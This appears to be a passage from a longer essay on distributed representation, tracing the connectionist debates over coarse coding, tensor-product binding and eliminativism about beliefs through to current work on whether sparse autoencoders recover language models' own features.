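The connectionist debate of the 1980s and 1990s showed that overlapping patterns can carry structured information and that later units can extract it. It did not settle which parts of such a pattern have contents of their own. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units that learns by changing its weights. Their opponents defended the classical view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules, much as in a computer program. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but many of their units were polysemantic, and the two sides disagreed about whether anything inside a network of such units could have content.

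### Distributed representation and coarse coding

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast local representations in a network, where each thing has its own unit, with distributed representations, where each thing has a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Hinton and his co-authors regarded the overlap as useful. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening the connections from the units active for chimpanzees, it tends to generalize this to gorillas, because the two patterns share many units. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the changes cancel out on the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions stays attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. Hinton had simulated a simple version of this in 1981. When the stored items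 are unrelated, the same spreading of effects does harm, and Hinton and colleagues note that people then call it interference.

Sharing units can also increase precision, as Hinton showed with coarse coding, which uses units that respond to large, overlapping ranges. Suppose 100 units have to record the position of a single dot in a square 10 centimetres wide. If each unit covers its own one-centimetre square, the active unit locates the dot to within one centimetre in each direction. If each unit covers a two-centimetre square instead, 25 units cover the whole area, ignoring the edges, so 100 units make four complete layers. Each layer is shifted half a centimetre in both directions from the one before. The dot now activates four units, one in each layer, and the area common to all four is only half a centimetre wide, so the 100 units locate the dot twice as precisely as before.

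In his notes on Hinton's analysis, Heidenreich writes that with n units of radius r in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy on a surface and quadruples it in three dimensions, but doesn't change it along a line. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, this accuracy comes with lower resolution, because two dots that are close together become hard to tell apart. Like superposition, coarse coding therefore works best when few things are present at once.

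A unit in such a code has unspecific but determinate content. It represents that there is a dot somewhere in its two-centimetre square, which does not make it ambiguous between the positions in that square. Unit 55 is harder to describe because cats and car fronts do not form a region of any obvious space.

In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, Tim van Gelder concluded that all distributed representations share "semantic superposition", the representation of several contents over the same space. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his 1991 claim that this covers virtually all the standard cases, but objects that superposition doesn't always distinguish connectionist schemes from classical ones, for example when a model represents concepts as collections of features.

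Van Gelder's sense of "superposition" is broader than the one now common in machine learning. In the earlier drawing with rotated directions, cats and cars each use both units, so their contents are superposed in his sense. But the two directions are at right angles and do not interfere, so they are not in superposition as Elhage and colleagues use the word. Van Gelder's definition also applies only if the pattern represents each of the contents, so it can't be used to decide whether the pattern does represent them.

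### John, Mary and the need for binding

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different places. A network that only activates its patterns for John, loving and Mary does not represent who loves whom, so it would be in the same state for both thoughts.

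Hinton and colleagues had already described one way around this. A network can have a separate group of units for each role, so that the pattern for chimpanzees appears in the "agent" group and the pattern for onions in the "patient" group. Only the roles then have fixed locations. But what the network learns about chimpanzees as agents does not automatically carry over to chimpanzees as patients, because the two groups have different connections.

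In his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Paul Smolensky imagined a network that represents a cup of coffee by activating units for small properties, such as an upright container, a porcelain surface, a hot liquid and a burnt smell. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves the hot liquid, the burnt smell and so on, which together represent coffee as we find it in a cup. The same subtraction with a can of coffee would leave something like granules, and with a coffee tree it would leave beans. These patterns for coffee are similar but not identical. Smolensky thought that constituents in a network work this way. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such patterns are not constituents, because a symbol has to be the same in every thought that contains it.

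Smolensky gave a more exact second answer in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He described a way to bind a value, such as John, to a variable, such as the agent role. Each unit computes the product of one number from the value's vector and one number from the variable's. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the agent role be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). Both role vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. To represent "John loves Mary", the network binds John to the agent role and Mary to the patient role, then adds the results.

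| Unit | What it multiplies | John as agent | Mary as patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first name number × first role number | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | first name number × second role number | 0.8 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 3 | second name number × first role number | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 4 | second name number × second role number | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1 |

"John loves Mary" gives the activations 3, −1, 2 and 1, and "Mary loves John" gives 2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4, so the network can now distinguish the two thoughts. A later layer recovers the agent of "John loves Mary" by taking the dot product of each pair of activations with the agent vector, (0.6, 0.8). Units 1 and 2 give 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and units 3 and 4 give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the vector for John. Using the patient vector in the same way gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

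These four units compute products, like the A × B cell in the account of mixed selectivity. No single unit represents John, Mary or a role, but together they represent the whole thought without error.

Recovering the names is less simple when the role vectors overlap. Suppose the patient role is (1, 0), whose overlap with the agent role is 0.6. The four activations are now 3.6, 0.8, 2.2 and 1.6. Reading them with the agent vector gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Because of this crosstalk, the result is closer to Mary than to John, and a decoder that picked the nearest name for each role would output "Mary loves Mary".

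A better decoder can still get the right answer. Multiplying each pair by (0, 1.25) instead gives exactly (1, 2), because (0, 1.25) has an overlap of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. In *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a set of lecture slides on Smolensky's paper, Penn notes that role vectors at right angles suit the simplest learning rule, while a rule that corrects its own errors needs only linear independence, which means that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Three roles in a space of two numbers can't meet even this condition. At least one role then can't be picked out by a weighted sum of the activations without also picking up another role, which is the same interference that occurs when a layer has more features than units.

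The scheme also needs many units. If names are represented by 100 numbers and roles by 10, it needs 1,000 units, and each level of nesting multiplies that number again. Trained language models may therefore bind things differently. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which Feng and Steinhardt described in 2023. These seem to work like cloakroom tickets, which match a coat to its owner but carry no information about either. *Relational Composition* warns that such vectors could look like features without having any interpretation in terms of the model's inputs, processing or outputs. A search for meaningful directions might therefore discard them, even though the network uses them.

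### Do the parts of a sum do any work?

Fodor and McLaughlin's main objection to tensor products was that their constituents can't explain how a network processes a thought, because only something actually present can be a cause. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, and a reader or a machine can respond to it. In the network, the four units have the activations 3, −1, 2 and 1. The numbers for John as agent, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, are terms in the sum that gives these activations, but they don't appear separately anywhere in the network.

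The four activations can be divided in infinitely many other ways. For example, with roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same sum consists of a name (3, 2) in one role and a name (−1, 1) in the other. The activations alone give no reason to prefer the division that contains John.

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, responded to Fodor and Pylyshyn by asking what compositional structure is. He later distinguished two kinds. In a concatenative scheme, such as written English, a whole physically contains its parts. In a functional scheme, reliable procedures combine the parts into a whole and recover them from it, but the whole need not contain them. Gödel numbering is an example, as it codes a formula as a single whole number from which arithmetic can recover every symbol. On this view, tensor products have genuine structure, and Fodor and McLaughlin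 had shown only that it is not concatenative.

But the network might never use a procedure that could recover the parts, so the distinction alone does not answer the point about causes. Sound is a better comparison. When a violin and a cello play together, the air at any point has one pressure at each moment, and that pressure can be divided into two parts in countless ways. A listener can still follow the cello alone, because different places in the inner ear respond to different frequencies. The cello's contribution has its own effects because of what produced it and how the ear responds.

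The layer in the example works similarly. To replace John with Mary as the agent, we add 1.2, 1.6, −0.6 and −0.8 to the four units, which changes all of them, to 4.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 0.2. The agent now reads as (3, 1), which is Mary, and the patient still reads as (3, 1). If causing something means that changing the cause alone would change the effect, the agent's identity is a cause of whatever the later layer does with it. Researchers can now make such changes in trained language models, one direction at a time, and the results are often specific enough to support this reply.

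So a part doesn't seem to need its own physical token to have causal effects. We still need a reason to choose one division over another, because adding an arbitrary vector to the layer can also change the output. The division into John and Mary is favoured because the later weights read along the role vectors. If they had read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the name (3, 2) would have been just as good a candidate for a constituent. The reply also depends on the readout being linear. After a ReLU, the effects of two parts need not add up, and if the role vectors overlap, changing the agent can also change what is read out for the patient.

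A weaker form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about thought also survives. Tensor products show that a network can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but nothing about networks in general guarantees that a network that can represent the first can also represent the second. Classical theorists thought this guarantee was what needed explaining. The guarantee matters less for a trained network, because we can check which combinations it handles.

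### Two networks and one extra belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a more radical conclusion from overlap, starting from how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. When she goes there, we assume that only one of these desires may have made her go. We also assume that someone can forget where the car keys are without forgetting anything else. Common sense thus treats beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own content, which may or may not influence behaviour on a given occasion.

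They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", neither of which was among the 16. They trained Network B the same way, with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs".

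In a traditional model of memory, the extra proposition, that fish have eggs, would be an identifiable extra item. Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of either network stores any one proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a given proposition helped to produce a given answer. They also saw no property that all the networks storing "Dogs have fur" had in common, at least none that a connectionist theory could describe. They argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist, any more than phlogiston does.

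The network had four hidden units for 16 propositions, so it could not give each proposition its own unit. The input codes also made some mixing unavoidable. The code for "legs" is exactly the codes for "scales" and "fins" combined. The network has to reject "Dogs have scales" and accept "Dogs have legs", so switching on the "fins" inputs has to raise the output for dogs. It has to accept "Fish have scales" and reject "Fish have legs", so switching on the same inputs has to lower the output for fish. A unit that only applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs can't do both, so the hidden layer has to respond to combinations of animal and property. The two networks show that storage without separate parts is possible, which is enough for a conditional thesis, but they are weak evidence about larger networks trained on other data.

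Ramsey and colleagues admitted they could not rule out that a network stores propositions separately in some way that casual inspection misses. Such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, they conceded, but they thought critics needed to show that it was likely. The search for features in trained networks is partly a search for something like this, although it mostly concerns patterns of activity rather than stored beliefs.

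Other critics suggested that a belief is a pattern of activity, such as the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably percentages) of Network A's four hidden units when it evaluates "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues replied that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas this pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. The belief can't be the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern either, because that tendency depends on the same weights as all the network's other tendencies and so can't be active while the others are idle.

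Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, questioned the inference that a belief has no effects if no separate part of a network stores it. Something spread out can still have effects. For example, geneticists treat the gene that causes sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct thing, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also saw no need for one account to cover both the beliefs a person holds while not thinking about them and the beliefs in use. The weights and the history of learning could explain the first kind, and the current pattern of activity could explain the second.

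Forster and Saidel offered a counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, a reply that went online in 2008. Egan describes their network as a very simple distributed one in which a single representation can be added or deleted. It refutes the argument only if the parts that can be changed separately are spread over the same units and weights as the rest.

Andy Clark proposed using counterfactuals to identify which beliefs cause an action. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she still would have if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause of the call, wherever the network stores it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, answered with the case of Inspector Clouseau. A butler claims he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the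 morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Suppose he concludes that the butler is lying because of what he knows about the train. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

In a network, an experimenter could remove the train belief's contribution while keeping the hotel belief's contribution at its actual value. This would deal with Stich's example only if the two contributions can be told apart, which Ramsey and colleagues denied. So the counterfactual test still requires finding the right parts.

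Stich himself later doubted that the argument could show that beliefs do not exist. A theory can be wrong about many properties of something real, as Ptolemy's astronomy was about the planets. Stich came to think there is probably no fact about how wrong a theory has to be before its terms refer to nothing.

### Clusters and polytopes

If neither single units nor single weights are the vehicles, regions of activation space might be. In *Associative Engines* (1993), Clark appealed to groups of similar hidden states. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich's review of the book, reports that Clark valued networks for storing many things in the same weights, for sensitivity to context, and for strong changes in representation during learning. A well-known example of such groups comes from NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that turned written English into speech sounds.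 Its hidden states fell into clusters, with those for vowels on one side and those for consonants on the other. Versions that started from different random weights ended with different weights but similar clusters. This provides the kind of shared property that Ramsey and colleagues thought was missing. (Churchland and his critics Fodor and Lepore disagreed about whether such similarity amounts to sameness of meaning.)

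Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that the vehicles of content in some networks are clusters of points, because later layers treat all the points in a cluster alike, and this explains why the network handles new samples correctly. Feraz Azhar proposed in 2016 that the vehicles are instead polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, such as a triangle in two dimensions or a cube in three. The regions of the hidden layer that lead to different outputs can have flat boundaries because units compute weighted sums and apply thresholds.

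*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* presented a similar idea from machine learning in 2022. Each ReLU unit divides the activations of the layer before it along a flat boundary, with the unit active on one side and zero on the other. The units in the later layers cut the space into polytopes, each identified by a list of ones and zeros that records which of those units are active. Within a polytope, the same units are always active, so the rest of the network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant. A direction should therefore keep its meaning inside a polytope, though its meaning may change outside.

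The invented layer that represents cats, cars and fish with two units shows how these proposals differ. Suppose two slightly different cats produce the activations (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). These points are close together, so they belong to one cluster. They also lie in one region if the most active unit in the next layer determines the output, because the cat unit is the most active of the three whenever both activations in a pair are above 0.5. But the first cat also slightly activates the car unit, and the second slightly activates the fish unit, so under the 2022 proposal they are in different polytopes, separated by a boundary through the middle of the cat cluster.

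The number of polytopes in a network grows exponentially with the number of units, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* examines a layer of InceptionV1 whose activations have 40,768 dimensions. The paper therefore proposes grouping neighbouring polytopes that compute similar functions. It reports that these groups can have a single meaning where a direction has several, and that polytope boundaries are denser between regions with different meanings. It also acknowledges that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, so using them is justified only if they predict more.

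Researchers who group polytopes need a standard of similarity. If they group polytopes because all the images in them show cats, they have used the content to find the vehicle. They can avoid this by grouping polytopes according to what the later layers do with them, as Shea does for clusters. This still doesn't settle the content, because an image of a car and a fish together produces (1, 1), in the middle of the points for cat images. Any vehicle defined by its position in this layer includes that image. Azhar defined content partly by mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and argued that this solves the disjunction problem. Any such solution has to come from the relation between the region and the images, because the shape of the region can't separate two images at the same point.

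### Composition and superposition

In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the old term "distributed representation" covers two different things. He takes his examples from Simon Thorpe, who described several codes for coloured shapes in 1989. Four colours and four shapes give 16 possible objects.

| Code | Neurons | What one neuron responds to | A red circle and a blue square at once |
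|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one colour with one shape | represented correctly |
| Compositional | 8 | one colour or one shape | same as a blue circle and a red square |
| Dense | 4 | half of the objects, roughly | not represented |

A compositional code represents an object by combining features that have their own meanings. A dense code gives each object an arbitrary pattern, as when four binary digits stand for 16 numbers, and is superposition taken to its limit. Olah regards the two as competing ways of using the same space. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 patterns. Ten features that can occur in any combination use up all of these patterns, but if only one thing is ever present at a time, the same neurons can distinguish 1,024 things. Real features fall in between, because they combine but are sparse. Olah adds that people often credit distributed representations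 with both generalising well and representing more features than there are neurons, although the generalisation comes from composition and the extra capacity from superposition.

The local code also illustrates a risk in testing for features with linear decoders. A decoder could detect red perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects, but Olah denies that the code has a feature for red, since no neuron or step in it groups red things together. A later layer with the same weights as the decoder would group them.

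Hinton's ape example is a case of composition, since the network generalises because all apes share part of a pattern, and that part has its own meaning. Coarse coding is closer to superposition, because its precision depends on a single dot being in only one place at a time. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection and Smolensky's reply were both about composition, but the crosstalk between Smolensky's role vectors is superposition. Van Gelder's definition includes superposition and also the simple rotation of directions, which Olah sets aside as trivial. Clusters suit things that exclude each other, like the speech sounds in NETtalk, but representing 20 properties that combine freely would take more than a million clusters, compared with 20 directions.

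Network A's inputs resemble another of Thorpe's codes, which mixes the two strategies. The first eight input units encode the animal and the last eight encode the property, and any animal can be paired with any property. But the three animals share units with one another, and so do the properties. Because the pattern for "legs" is the sum of the patterns for "scales" and "fins", the code works only if each proposition mentions only one property. A statement that fish have scales and fins would have the same input as the false statement that they have legs.

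## Do sparse autoencoders recover a network's own features?

Sparse autoencoders recover some of a network's features, but the features they list also depend on the dictionary size, the training penalty and sometimes chance. Researchers who study a language model have to infer its features from its activations, whereas the connectionists chose the codes in their own examples.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

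Researchers run a network on a large body of text or images and record one layer's activation vector h for each input. They then train a second network to rebuild these vectors. Its single hidden layer is usually much wider than the layer it describes, and the units of that hidden layer are the latents. In symbols:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, in which each latent is an ordinary ReLU unit with the layer's activations as its inputs. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the dictionary D is one latent's direction in activation space, with length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds up the results and a constant vector c.

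Training adjusts U, b, D and c to lower this loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total activity of the latents multiplied by a chosen number λ. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without the penalty, such a wide network could copy its input. The directions must keep a length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving the latents' activations and doubling the lengths of their directions.

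The penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose one latent could rebuild a vector perfectly with an activation of 1. The loss at an activation of z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the activation settles at 0.9. Shi and colleagues review several designs that avoid this. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active latents for each input instead of penalizing total activity.

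Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries before settling on the autoencoder (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). They chose it partly because it can process billions of activation vectors, and they also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder that computes only weighted sums and ReLUs is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers. This restriction makes sense if a feature's content depends on how the network uses it downstream. Rajamanoharan and others made a similar argument in 2024 but did not test it.

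A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input, so it approximates a step of the computation instead of a single set of activations. Within this approximation, if a latent in a later layer is active, an earlier latent's influence on it is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a number that researchers can calculate from the weights alone. Grindrod thinks transcoders and autoencoders find largely overlapping sets of features. But if part of a layer dealt mainly with word endings, its transcoder would have mostly latents for word endings, while an autoencoder would have to capture everything in the activations. It is unclear which describes activity better. Dunefsky and others found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on three small models, but researchers who trained both on Google's Gemma 2 found that transcoders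 did worse in all six layers they compared.

### When sparsity identifies the directions

The earlier drawing with rotated directions shows why a sparsity penalty might find the right directions. A cat produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and a car produces (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose no image shows both. A dictionary with one direction for cats and one for cars can rebuild each vector exactly with a single latent at 1. A dictionary with directions along the units' axes, pointing right, left and up, also rebuilds each vector exactly, but it needs two latents at 0.71, for a total of 1.41 instead of 1. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty favors the cat and car directions.

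Researchers hope that the same reasoning works for networks whose features nobody knows. They have to assume that features are directions, that each feature needs only one direction, that few features are active at once, that a single layer contains the whole feature, and that the activations determine a single dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that evidence often cannot distinguish between several hypotheses, and then supports only what they have in common. They think a trained autoencoder is evidence that the activations have a sparse description, but not that this description is unique.

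Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give the theoretical case for recovery. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether there is an elephant, generate each image and can be worked out from it. If a network learns to classify the images perfectly and needs all the variables to do so, theorems imply that its activations are a linear function of the variables. If the variables are also sparse, a sparse dictionary can recover them, though not their original order. As an illustration, they added a trained vision network's activation vectors for an elephant and a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both.

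The argument has a gap because, as Shi and colleagues note, the theorem about linearity assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, while superposition usually means having fewer. Chen and others proved in 2025 that one type of sparse autoencoder recovers the true features if the activations arise in a particular way, but in the cases that Cui and others analysed, even the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Nobody can check directly whether a language model's features meet such conditions.

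### Evidence that the latents are meaningful

Sparse coding made word vectors easier to interpret before anyone applied it to large language models. In one test, people see a group of words that score highly on one dimension, plus one that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. Klindt and colleagues report that when Murphy and others replaced ordinary word vectors with sparse ones in 2012, accuracy rose from 46% to 92%.

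In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the team studied one with 4,096 in detail. They reported that a typical latent was interpretable and that similar latents appeared in different models. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description.

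Dictionaries grew quickly after that. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million latents on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million were ever active. OpenAI researchers trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google researchers released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and warned that its 30 million latents did not amount to 30 million distinct features, since many probably overlap.

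There are too many latents for people to practically inspect, so researchers automated the scoring. A language model describes each latent, and the score measures how well a language model can predict from that description where the latent will be active in other text. A high score shows that the description fits the latent's activity, but not that the network uses the latent's direction, or that the latent is one feature rather than a mixture of several that a short description happens to cover.

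Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know the position that a good player has to track. Karvonen and others trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned from the written moves of chess games. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board position, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a network with random weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that autoencoders find something the network learned. But linear decoders trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some information that was in the network. On a second measure, how well single latents detect particular facts about the position, the autoencoders scored only 0.48 and the decoders 0.98.

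*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task that researchers already understood fairly well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on the identity of each name and on which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for each of these properties from labelled sentences. Some autoencoders trained on sentences of this type allowed edits to the model's behaviour that were almost as precise as edits made with these directions. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse, though this may partly be because the researchers spent less effort tuning them.

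### Five latents or six

A latent can be fully interpretable without matching any of the network's features. Suppose every image shows a circle or a square that is red, green or blue. A layer has five orthogonal feature directions, one for each shape and one for each colour. A red circle's activation vector is the sum of the circle direction and the red direction. A dictionary could have a latent for each of the five directions or for each of the six combinations of shape and colour.

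| | Five latents | Six latents |
|---|---|---|
| What a latent responds to | one shape or one colour | one shape in one colour |
| Latents active for a red circle | circle, red | red circle |
| Total latent activity | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The sum of two perpendicular unit-length directions has length 1.41, so the red-circle latent needs an activation of 1.41. The encoder can compute this exactly by adding the activations along the red and circle directions, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 1.41, which gives zero or less unless both are present. The two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, but the six-latent dictionary has a lower penalty. If the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations, the advantage is larger, because one latent is active instead of two.

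The network has five features by construction. If a unit in the next layer responds to anything red, the latent for red circles accurately describes the images but not the network's parts. If each unit in the next layer instead responds to one combination of color and shape, the case for the six latents is stronger. The activations are the same either way, so an autoencoder trained on them learns the same latents.

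Even with five latents, the directions are not fully determined. Every image has exactly one shape and one colour, so adding the same small vector to both shape directions and subtracting it from all three colour directions leaves every image's activations unchanged.

The number of latents also matters. With 20 shapes and 30 colours, there are 50 separate properties and 600 combinations. A dictionary of 100 latents could represent the properties but only a few of the combinations, while a dictionary of 1,000 would have room for all 600 combinations.

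Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Cunningham and others found separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts and took these to be finer units of meaning. That may be right, but splitting can also happen when the data contain no finer features. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for nearly every penalty they tried. In GPT-2 Small, they also found that the simple fact of which name came first was spread over at least ten latents, each active for a small set of sentences with no obvious theme.

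### General latents with holes

Chanin and others identified a related problem called absorption, where a general latent stops responding to some of its instances because a more specific latent responds to them instead. Suppose that a layer has one direction for words beginning with S and another, at right angles, for the word "short". The word "sun" activates only the S direction, and "short" activates both. A dictionary that matches the two directions needs two latents for "short", with a total activity of 2. If the "short" latent's direction is instead the sum of the two, scaled to length 1, that latent alone can reconstruct "short" exactly with an activity of 1.41. The S latent can avoid responding to "short" by subtracting the activation along the original "short" direction, which changes nothing for "sun".

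Something similar happened in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it was inactive for "short", while a latent for the word "short" was active. When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. Zeroing any other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5. The effect of the "short" latent disappeared when they removed the part of it along the S direction, which they had found with a linear decoder. The S information was therefore present for "short", but the dictionary had assigned it to the wrong latent.

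Someone who labelled the general latent "begins with S" might see that it does not activate on "short" and conclude that the model had not detected the S. They could change the label to "begins with S but is not 'short'", which would fit the latent's activity better. But the experiment suggests that this exception comes from the autoencoder and not from the model, so absorption counts against the method and gives no reason to think that the model's own features have such content.

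It is less clear how common absorption is. Across many dictionaries, the average rate reached about 0.35, and it was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues point out that this measure covers only first letters, uses hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives.

A Matryoshka autoencoder reduces the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations without the rest. In the example with shapes and colours, if the first five latents have to do this, they can't be five of the six combinations, because no sum of those latents with positive activations gives the sixth. They can be the two shapes and three colours. In Gemma 2 2B, the design lowered first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 while explaining only two percentage points less of the variance. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark that compared more than 200 dictionaries, found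 that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew for every design except Matryoshka.

Matryoshka dictionaries still require the researcher to choose the sizes of the nested parts, and their design assumes that general features should come first. They did no better than other designs on the board-game models, where researchers know the features in advance. They show that some kinds of absorption are avoidable, but not that their hierarchy is the network's own.

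### Tests with known directions

Artificial data provide the most direct test of recovery, because researchers choose the true directions. Korznikov and others (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents on sparse combinations of them. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

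Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them on the same kind of data. When the researchers made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in real text, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across designs. For the two popular designs, nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the directions that produced them, and whether it does depends a lot on the design and the data.

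These failures count against the method, because there was a correct answer and the method missed it. But the random directions that Korznikov and others used only roughly imitate a language model's features, because they were unrelated to each other. A benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included related and nested features, and there too some autoencoders reconstructed the activations well without finding the right directions.

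### Random directions that score well

For language models, researchers rely on indirect scores, such as those from automated interpretability. Korznikov and others tested what these scores measure by restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In some versions they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, in others they froze the encoder weights at theirs, and in others they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They trained the remaining parameters on a real model's activations.

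These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a given concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts in the model by changing latents. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is extremely unlikely to have a cosine of 0.8 with any particular feature, so the scores must come mostly from something other than learning the right directions.

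Training still helped somewhat. The gap was larger, between 3% and 8%, when the test allowed five latents per concept instead of one. The restricted autoencoders also still learned their thresholds and at least one set of weights, so they were not fully random. On the task with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with a fixed random decoder was much worse than trained ones at making precise edits. That test seems to depend on the directions in a way the other scores do not.

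Another control is to train dictionaries on networks with random weights. These dictionaries scored very badly on chess, but on one of SAEBench's measures for language models they scored higher than dictionaries from the trained model. That measure compares each model with its own starting point, which is lower for the random model, so the higher score doesn't mean that the random model contained better features. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others for a similar warning that automated interpretability scores can be high even for random structure.

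A 2026 audit by Chanin also found problems with the benchmark. The audit included a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 of the true directions in artificial data, each with exactly the right activations. One measure ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Failures like these weaken the evidence for recovery, because a good score might not mean that a dictionary has the right directions. But they aren't evidence that networks lack definite features, since the scores would be unreliable even if the features were there.

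### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary rebuilds a language model's activations completely. The one with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet left at most 35% of the variance unexplained. Engels and others fitted a formula for the unexplained share to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and got 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317) for n latents. This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The formula may not hold for dictionaries larger than those they tested, but it suggests that adding latents won't eliminate the error.

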